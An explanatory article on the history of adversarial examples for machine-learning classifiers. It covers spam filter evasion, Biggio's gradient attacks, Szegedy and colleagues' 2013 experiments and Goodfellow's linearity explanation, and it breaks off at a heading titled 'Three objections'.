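# Adversarial Examples at Google: The 2013 Discovery and the Linearity Explanation

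## Image classifiers, small perturbations and the attacks known before 2013

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network labels a picture correctly, an attacker alters the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the network then labels the altered picture an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal reported this in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all at Google, argued that this happens because neural networks behave almost like linear functions of their input, and a linear function in thousands of dimensions can change a great deal when every coordinate changes a little. This claim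 is the linear explanation, and researchers have been testing it ever since.

### From pixels to a prediction

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and dividing each by the maximum value, 255, turns the picture into a point $x$ in $[0,1]^{784}$. Colour pictures have three values per pixel, for red, green and blue.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits in the format just described, so a classifier for it has 784 inputs and ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. ImageNet is far larger, and its competition version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, each photograph is a vector of 150,528 numbers.

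A classifier is a function from such a vector to a label. A neural network computes this function in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One common choice is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and flattens out for large positive and negative inputs. Another is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which returns zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear.

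The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. To change the predicted label here, an attacker has to close the gap of 1 between the first two logits.

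### The gradient with respect to the input

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is.

Training adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. To find that direction, the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation can also compute this gradient, with about the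 same amount of computation.

Write $\eta$ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the image. For a small enough $\eta$,

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J.$$

If a classifier's score is linear, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the approximation is exact and the gradient is the weight vector $w$ for every image. For a neural network, the gradient differs from image to image, and the approximation holds only near $x$. Much of the linear explanation concerns how far from $x$ it holds.

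Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For an image of four pixels, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$. The perturbation (0.2, 0, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm but twice the L∞ norm. An attacker limited to an L∞ norm of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could therefore use the first perturbation but not the second.

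The difference between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. Changing every value by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.1 on any dataset. Its L2 norm is $0.1\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ input values, which comes to 2.8 on MNIST, 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. Both norms only roughly approximate how noticeable a change is to a person.

### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls such an attacker white-box, meaning one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much. Researchers study white-box attacks because they show how a system performs against the strongest attacker it could face.

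A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If the outputs include probabilities or logits, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. The crudest way is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the score changes, which on ImageNet would take about 150,000 queries for a single gradient. Recent attacks use better methods and, according to NIST, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can still take random steps along the boundary between two classes, looking for a point closer to the original image. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to create an adversarial example, and submit that example to the target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer.

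Grey-box attackers fall in between: they may know the type of model but not its weights. Even black-box attackers know something about their target. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what kind of pictures it was trained on.

### Spam filters, 2004

People were deliberately fooling classifiers long before anyone tried it on deep networks, and spammers were the first to do it professionally. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled the contest as a formal game in which one player builds a filter and the other edits spam to get past it, incurring a penalty for each edit.

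The spam filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method. For each word in a message, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds these numbers and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The total is a linear function of which words are present, so a spammer who knows the numbers can easily evade the filter by adding the words that lower the total most until it falls below the threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer lost one unit for each added word and gained 20 for a delivered spam email, and so could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

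The test set was a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam emails. When blocking a legitimate message was penalized ten times as heavily as letting spam through, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails if they were unaltered, all 481 if the spammer could add words, and 408 if the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer by estimating the chance that each incoming message is a disguised version of another spam email. This filter missed 93 spam emails under the word-adding attack and 164 under the synonym attack. The recovery is impressive but depends on two strong assumptions: each player knows all of the other's costs, and the spammer plans as if the filter were still the naive one. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding game, they found no equilibrium.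 Words the spammer used in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again.

*Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, was an early response to the assumption that attackers have full knowledge of the classifier. It examined how an attacker might learn enough about an unknown classifier to evade it. Defenders, meanwhile, noticed that a filter is easy to evade if it relies on a few heavily weighted words. According to Biggio and Roli, several groups had proposed before 2010 to spread the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words. The weakness of linear classifiers was therefore well known in this community, as was the idea that it depends on how the weights are distributed.

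### Gradients against nonlinear classifiers, 2013

Many people in the field suspected that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 experiment that seemed to support this, in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest margin on either side, and a suitable "kernel", a measure of similarity between inputs, lets the boundary curve. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past the curved version, which Šrndić and Laskov attributed to its nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for any others, so its failure was weak evidence that a better attack would fail too.

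The better one came the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, start from a score $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Given a malicious input $x^0$, the attacker solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ is a distance and $d_{\max}$ the budget. The method is gradient descent on the input. Take a small step that lowers $g$, return to the edge of the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeat. The attacker does not stop on just crossing the boundary, since the defender could undo that by shifting the threshold slightly, but pushes $g$ as low as the budget allows.

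Any classifier with a differentiable score will do. For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ the weight from input $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ the weight from the unit to the output. (Here $g$ runs from 0 to 1, so the boundary sits at a threshold in between.)

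The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by counts of about 100 structural keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear SVM. Because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the attacker raises the count of the most heavily weighted keyword to its limit and then moves on to the next. SVMs with a curved boundary took somewhat more additions to evade, but the attack worked on them too.

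Neural networks looked much more robust because their gradient contains the factor $g(1-g)$. When the network is almost certain that a file is malicious, $g$ is close to 1, so this factor is close to zero and the gradient gives the attacker almost no guidance. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that rewards inputs resembling known legitimate files. This term moved the attack out of the flat region, and it succeeded far more often. The apparent robustness was an early case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain nearby.

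They also tried an attacker who could not see the target classifier. This attacker trained a surrogate classifier on 100 files, using the target's outputs as labels, and attacked the surrogate. Success rates dropped only slightly.

The paper uses images as a toy demonstration. It attacks a linear SVM trained on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s, and limits the total change across the 784 pixels (the L1 norm) to 5,000 grey levels. The attack turned a 3 into an image that the SVM classified as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. The set-up did not require the change to be imperceptible to humans.

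### The question of priority

Biggio and Roli dispute the claim, made in many later papers, that the subject began with Szegedy and colleagues. They date it to the 2004 attacks on spam filters, which they call the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They describe the gradient-based attack as a "parallel discovery" by their own group, which wanted to evade security software, and Szegedy's, which wanted to understand what deep networks learn. They add that computer vision researchers later rediscovered several ideas already known in security, including surrogate models and projected gradient attacks.

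*Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), a lecture at Berkeley, gives a timeline of attacks that starts in 2004, when Dalvi fooled a spam filter. In 2013, Biggio fooled neural nets, and then Szegedy fooled ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly". Goodfellow's own "cheap, closed form attack", the fast gradient sign method, followed in 2014. The same list appears in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017). NIST treats Biggio's and Szegedy's 2013 discoveries as independent.

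*Wild Patterns* overstates the case when it credits the 2013 evasion paper with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learners. The evasion paper describes its digit classifier as an SVM with a linear kernel, as does *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library that includes the demonstration as a script. The neural networks in the paper took PDF keywords as input. Biggio's group does have a good claim to the first gradient attack on a neural network, but credit for the imperceptible change to a photograph belongs to Szegedy's group.

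### What researchers expected of a good classifier

Accurate image recognition was still new in 2013. The 60-million-parameter network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* had won the ImageNet competition only the year before. Earlier systems failed so often that nobody needed a special attack to break them. Goodfellow recalls in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that people were more surprised when recognition worked than when it failed.

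Once deep learning worked, researchers were puzzled by how networks generalize over long distances. Two photographs of one object from different angles can be far apart as vectors of pixels, yet a deep network often gives both the right label. Generalization over short distances seemed to need no explanation. Szegedy and colleagues state the assumption that around a training image $x$ there is a small radius $\varepsilon$ such that the model gives the correct class a high probability at every point $x + r$ with $\lVert r \rVert < \varepsilon$. A tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows, and many kernel methods rely on this kind of smoothness. Engineers were already training networks on slightly deformed copies of their images to make the networks more robust.

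The earlier attacks gave little reason to doubt any of this, because they made large changes to their inputs. A reader would easily notice twenty extra words in a spam email, and the image of a 3 that was classified as a 7 had changed by thousands of grey levels in total.

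## The 2013 experiments that found imperceptible perturbations

Szegedy and colleagues needed far smaller changes. On ImageNet photographs, their perturbations changed each pixel value by an average of less than two grey levels out of 255, and the network gave every altered picture the wrong label they had chosen for it. Three of the seven authors, Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan, worked at Google. Wojciech Zaremba, Joan Bruna and Rob Fergus were at New York University, and Fergus also worked at Facebook. Ian Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal.

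### How the effect came to light

In Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, an interview with the company's founder, Szegedy recalls finding adversarial examples in 2011, about two years before the paper appeared, and not publishing them sooner out of laziness. He and his manager had planned a paper on "blind spots" in neural networks but never wrote it. Zaremba then suggested a joint paper collecting several odd findings about networks. Some contributors withdrew their material because they decided it wasn't interesting enough, so the paper was mostly about adversarial examples but kept a title meant for a broader collection.

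Only second-hand accounts describe how Szegedy noticed the effect. According to Chadha's lecture notes *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), which follow a talk by Goodfellow, Szegedy wanted to understand how an image classifier works. He took a picture of one object and used gradient ascent to change it until the network classified it as another. The picture hardly changed, though one would expect it to start looking like the new object, so the result at first looked like a bug.

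Szegedy's own date for the work is more plausible than 2013. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) cites a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio as his earliest written record of it. Goodfellow also says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. The term then meant images with a small or imperceptible change, but he later came to prefer a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake.

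### Searching for the smallest change

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $l$ a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces this label:

$$\min_r \; \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. The first is awkward for an optimizer, because a label is either right or wrong and gives no hint of which way to move. They therefore replaced it with a penalty, the network's loss for the label $l$, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour that label:

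$$\min_r \; c\,\lVert r \rVert_2 + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The constant $c$ sets the penalty for changing the image. If $c is very high, the penalty outweighs the benefit of any change, and the best choice is $r = 0$. If $c$ is close to zero, even large changes add little penalty. A line search tries different values of $c$ to find one between these extremes, where the perturbation is just large enough to produce the label $l$. The paper describes a search for the smallest $c$ that works, which looks like a slip, since a smaller $c$ allows a larger perturbation in this formula. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the search as one for the value of $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example.

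For each value of $c$, the researchers solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard minimization algorithm. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, and can get near a minimum in far fewer steps. But describing the curvature of a function of $m$ variables takes $m^2$ second derivatives, or about 23 billion for an ImageNet photograph. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the curvature from successive gradients. For example, if the slope along a line drops from 4 to 2 over one unit of distance, another unit should bring it to zero. The "L" stands for limited memory, because the algorithm stores a handful of recent steps and gradient changes instead of an estimate of every second derivative. "Box-constrained" means that it keeps every variable within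 fixed limits, here 0 and 1.

L-BFGS may return a larger perturbation than necessary, because a neural network's loss generally isn't convex as a function of the image. The method may stop at a local minimum when a lower one exists. If the loss were convex, every local minimum would also be the global minimum, and the method would find it.

This error can only overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Any perturbation that fools the network proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, and a better search can only find a closer one. The networks were therefore at least as fragile as the distances reported by Szegedy's group indicate. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) suggest that such attacks work so reliably, even though the problem is intractable in principle, because an image doesn't have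 to be the optimal solution to be misclassified. They add that Carlini and colleagues later found smaller perturbations with another optimizer and different objectives.

### Ostriches, cars and digits

Szegedy and colleagues measured the distortion of an image as the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

This is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which makes images of different sizes comparable.

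The best-known pictures from the experiments show attacks on AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues' competition-winning network. The attack turned photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, including one of a school bus, into images that it labeled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. The researchers had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print. They state that they chose the examples at random, without discarding any failures.

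Szegedy's group also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that other Google researchers had trained, without labels, on some 10 million images from YouTube. The group put a simple car detector on top of the network's last layer, then altered pictures of cars so that the detector no longer recognized them. On every network they studied, they found an adversarial example close to each image they tried.

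The measurements are most detailed on MNIST, where the researchers compared six small classifiers. Three were linear, with a single layer of weights followed by a softmax. They differed only in weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights that shrinks them during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units. The sixth had one hidden layer of 400 units trained as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with a softmax classifier on top. The last column below gives the average distortion that reduced each classifier's accuracy on the training images to 0%.

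| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 1$ | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, 100 + 100 hidden units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, 200 + 200 hidden units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations do. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either sigmoid network, though it was larger than the adversarial distortion for both. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 4% to 5% of the images. The researchers also show digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion. A person can hardly read these digits, but accuracy was still 51%. A perturbation's harm depends mainly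 on its direction, and a random direction is almost never harmful.

The MNIST perturbations are small but visible, so the evidence for imperceptible perturbations comes from the photographs. A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels, which over 784 pixels gives an L2 norm of 1.7. Goodfellow looked for the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s, and found a 4 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 2.83. The typical perturbation is therefore more than half as large as the distance between these two digits.

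### Linear classifiers were just as fragile

The abstract of the 2013 paper describes a property of deep neural networks, but the table doesn't show that the property is specific to them. The linear classifier with the weakest weight decay needed a distortion of 0.062, which falls between the figures for the two sigmoid networks. It misclassifies 6.7% of its unaltered training images, which therefore need no distortion, but this can lower the average only slightly. The comparison may make the deep networks look more robust than they are, because the search is less likely to have overshot the smallest distortion needed on a linear classifier, whose loss is convex.

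Stronger weight decay made the linear classifiers harder to fool but less accurate. Raising $\lambda$ from $10^{-4}$ to 1 somewhat more than doubled the distortion needed to fool them and nearly tripled their test error, to 20%. Szegedy's group included this extreme setting to see whether adversarial examples would still exist, and found that they did.

These three rows received little attention at first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) object in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people had often read the results as a flaw specific to deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". Their linear explanation starts from this observation.

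### The first measurements of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the optimizer was only exploiting quirks specific to each network. If it was, a perturbation made for one network should be harmless to another, so they gave the adversarial examples made for each of the six MNIST classifiers to the other five.

Many of them transferred, though the autoencoder was the most resistant. Examples made for the sigmoid network with 200 + 200 units caused errors of 20.3% in the smaller sigmoid network and 38.2% in the linear classifier with weak weight decay, both far above those classifiers' ordinary error rates. The examples that transferred best came from the linear classifier with $\lambda = 1$ and caused errors of 34% to 76% in the others, but they were also the most distorted, at 0.14. Examples made for the linear classifier with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ produced an error of 22.7% in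 the one with $\lambda = 1$, which is only slightly above its 21.2% error on the same images without distortion.

All six classifiers had learned from the same images, which could explain why they shared weaknesses. The researchers therefore split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C both had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. The researchers then made adversarial examples from the test images for each network and tested them on all three. They also scaled up each perturbation, raising the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, and repeated the test. Each cell gives the error rate before and after scaling.

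| Examples made for | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100% → 100% | 26.2% → 98% | 5.9% → 43% |
| B (first half) | 6.25% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 5.1% → 22% |
| C (second half) | 8.2% → 27% | 8.2% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| Gaussian noise of equal size | 2.2% → 2.6% | 2.6% → 2.8% | 2.4% → 2.7% |

At their original size, perturbations made for a network trained on one half of the data rarely fooled a network trained on the other half. Examples made for A raised C's error from 2.1% on the unaltered test images to 5.9%. When the same perturbations were enlarged, C misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A likely reason is that the search stops as soon as it crosses the first network's decision boundary, so the original perturbation is too small if the second network's boundary lies slightly further out.

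The training data seem to matter more than the design. With stretched perturbations, A and B fooled each other almost every time despite their different layer sizes. A and C share a design but no training images, and they fooled each other less often, 43% of the time in one direction and 27% in the other. These are three small networks trained on one easy dataset, so the numbers may not carry over to larger networks. The results still rule out the idea that adversarial examples are merely accidents of one training run.

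The researchers concluded that the examples were "somewhat universal" and might therefore be useful as training data. They reported an encouraging first trial on MNIST.

### How far each layer can stretch a change

The abstract calls the functions that networks learn "fairly discontinuous". Taken literally, this is wrong, because networks of this kind are built from continuous functions. The heading "The Learned Classifier Isn't Perceptually Continuous", from *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), is better, because the output can change a great deal when the input changes too little for a person to see.

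Szegedy and colleagues tried to bound how much it can change. A function $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every change $r$,

$$\lVert \phi(x+r) - \phi(x) \rVert \le L \, \lVert r \rVert.$$

The output can then change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. If layer $k$ has the constant $L_k$, then the product $L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$ is a valid constant for the whole network, since layer $k$ multiplies the size of a change by at most $L_k$.

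For a layer that computes $\max(0, Wx + b)$, the bound is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the most that $W$ can multiply a vector's length by. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 triples vectors along one axis and halves them along the other, so its bound is 3. Adding the bias $b$ doesn't change the distance between two points, and the ReLU never increases it. Pooling layers that keep the largest of several values don't increase distances either.

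The researchers calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Even the first layer can nearly triple a perturbation. The product of the eight bounds, leaving out the normalization layers, is about 793,000.

The researchers warn that this large figure does not prove the network is unstable. It is the product of the layers' bounds, and the network can reach it only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged.

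A small bound $L$, on the other hand, would guarantee that perturbations below a useful size can't change the label. If the highest logit leads the next by $g$, the vector of logits has to move by at least $g/\sqrt{2}$ for the label to change, so no perturbation with an L2 norm below $g/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change it. With a lead of 10 and AlexNet's $L$ of 793,000, the guaranteed radius is about 0.000009, hundreds of times smaller than a change of one grey level in a single pixel value. Szegedy's group suggested penalizing large bounds during training to reduce $L$. They also acknowledged that the analysis doesn't explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since it only limits how sensitive a single network can be.

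### Pockets like the rational numbers

The experiments led Szegedy and colleagues to ask how a network that generalizes well, and so gets nearly all new images right, can fail on images that look identical to them.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every input, much like the rational numbers among the reals. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, yet a number drawn at random from a continuous interval has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, adversarial examples might occupy tiny "pockets" of the input space that a test set or random noise would almost never hit, but that an optimizer could find near any image. This fits the high test accuracy, the harmlessness of noise and the attack's success on every attempt.

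The comparison with fractions can't be exact. A network's logits vary continuously with its input, so an image that it misclassifies by some margin is surrounded by a small ball of images that it also misclassifies. An image that it classifies correctly by some margin is likewise surrounded by correctly classified images, so adversarial examples can't be scattered through every region as fractions are. At most, there could be very many, very small pockets of adversarial examples.

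Even this looser version fits poorly with the paper's own data. A linear classifier has no pockets, because it divides the input space into at most ten regions for ten digits, each convex and bounded by flat surfaces. Yet its adversarial examples were as close as those of the sigmoid networks. Stretching the perturbations by about two thirds should also have carried images out of tiny pockets, but the error of the network under attack stayed at 100% in all three cases. Transfer is hard to explain as well. As Goodfellow and colleagues argue, if adversarial examples occur only at very precise locations, it is surprising that separately trained networks have them in the same places.

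The hypothesis also doesn't explain why training would produce pockets. Szegedy and his colleagues presented it only as a possible explanation and admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, point out that adversarial images would be much less worrying if they were isolated points or filled only thin pockets, because an attacker would have to hit them precisely. If they fill large, compact regions, small disturbances won't remove them.

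Ten years later, *Multi-attacks* (2023) returned to a version of the idea that the space around an image is finely divided. It describes a single perturbation that, added to more than 100 ImageNet photographs, makes a classifier assign each one to a class chosen in advance. With $n$ images and $C$ classes, there are $C^n$ ways to choose the target classes. If a suitable perturbation exists for every choice, the space around an image must contain roughly that many distinct regions, a number with a hundred or more digits. This rough estimate comes from what the paper calls a "simple toy theory", and it extrapolates from the choices tried to all possible ones. It still makes the idea harder to dismiss, although the 2013 version cannot explain adversarial examples in the linear classifiers.

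### Random directions inside a network

The 2013 paper opens with a different finding, about what the individual units of a network represent. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly. If those images all showed white flowers, researchers concluded that the unit detected white flowers. In symbols, they looked for the images $x$ with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations in a layer and $e_i$ is the vector that picks out unit $i$.

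Szegedy and colleagues repeated this with a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$, which combines all the units in the layer. On a convolutional network for MNIST and on AlexNet, the images with the largest $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$ again seemed to belong together. In AlexNet, one random direction gave images of white dogs, and another gave images of dogs with brown heads. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains the meaning, and that single units have no special status.

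The evidence is groups of images that look coherent to a person. People readily find a common theme in a handful of images, and the paper doesn't measure whether single units give clearer themes than random directions. The idea that a network's features need not correspond to individual units nevertheless reappears in later work on superposition.

### Recognition

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* appeared at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR (2024) named it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award, which covered papers from 2013 and 2014. The winner was Diederik Kingma and Max Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The program chairs credited the runner-up with helping to start research on both adversarial attacks and defences against them.

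## The argument that linearity in high dimensions is enough

Before December 2014, people mostly suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too nonlinear, perhaps in combination with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. Their argument combines five claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

- Linear behaviour in a high-dimensional input space is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.
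- Real networks are linear enough for this to apply to them. Designers like ReLUs and maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions) because nearly linear units are easier to train. They also tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly on the middle part of the curve, which is almost straight.
- Linearity is the primary cause of the vulnerability of neural networks.
- Linearity explains transfer. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is also roughly aligned with another's.
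- More nonlinear models would resist. The main example is the RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored point. Such models are harder to train.

The calculation below bears only on the claim that linearity is sufficient. The other four are about trained networks, so they need experiments.

### A sum of many small terms

Suppose that a classifier computes a linear score $w \cdot x$. (When it has to choose between two logits, $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.) Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image gives

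$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta.$$

The attacker wants to make $w \cdot \eta$ as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. Pixel $i$ contributes $w_i \eta_i$, which can be at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$. The attacker reaches this maximum for every pixel at once by adding $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting $\varepsilon$ where it is negative, so that $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. If $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight, the score shifts by

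$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

For example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The average weight size is 1, so the score rises by $0.1 \times 1 \times 4 = 0.4$. With more pixels, the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at 0.1, but the increase in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

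Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the contributions cancel. The resulting shift has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$, which equals $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ if every weight has magnitude $m$. The table uses budgets from the 2014 experiments.

| Images | $n$ | $\varepsilon$ | Adversarial shift, $\varepsilon m n$ | Typical random shift, $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ |
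|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.25 | $196m$ | $7m$ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.007 | about $1{,}054m$ | about $2.7m$ |

The adversarial perturbation is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as the noise, or 28 times on MNIST and 388 times on ImageNet. This agrees with the 2013 finding that noise larger than the adversarial distortion caused hardly any errors. The two rows can't be compared directly, because $m$ may differ between the two classifiers.

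Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. The classifier responds to the faint pattern that matches its weights, even if a person sees only the much stronger original image. A linear classifier can't avoid this by becoming insensitive to small changes around each training image, because a linear function that is constant around one image is constant everywhere and can't tell any two images apart.

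### Why the budget applies to each pixel

The L∞ norm suits this argument because it limits each pixel value separately. Goodfellow and colleagues also justify it by how digital images store brightness. An 8-bit image records each value in steps of 1/255 of the full range and discards anything finer. They argue that if the classes are well separated, a classifier should give the same answer when every pixel's change is too small for the sensor or file format to register. Their $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the input scale of GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 ImageNet classifier.

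This reasoning is sound for a single pixel but weaker for a pattern across many pixels. Rounding errors in different pixels tend to cancel in a sum, so a faint pattern spread over 150,000 values can be real information even if it changes each value by less than one rounding step. It is not necessarily irrational for a classifier to respond to such a pattern, even though people can't see it.

On MNIST, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, so sensor precision can't justify it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argue that each pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate a change of a quarter of the range in either direction, and people can still read the digits.

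Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this choice of norm reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by $\varepsilon$ and changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ have the same L∞ norm, though a person would notice the second change far more easily. They use the L2 norm instead.

### Three objections

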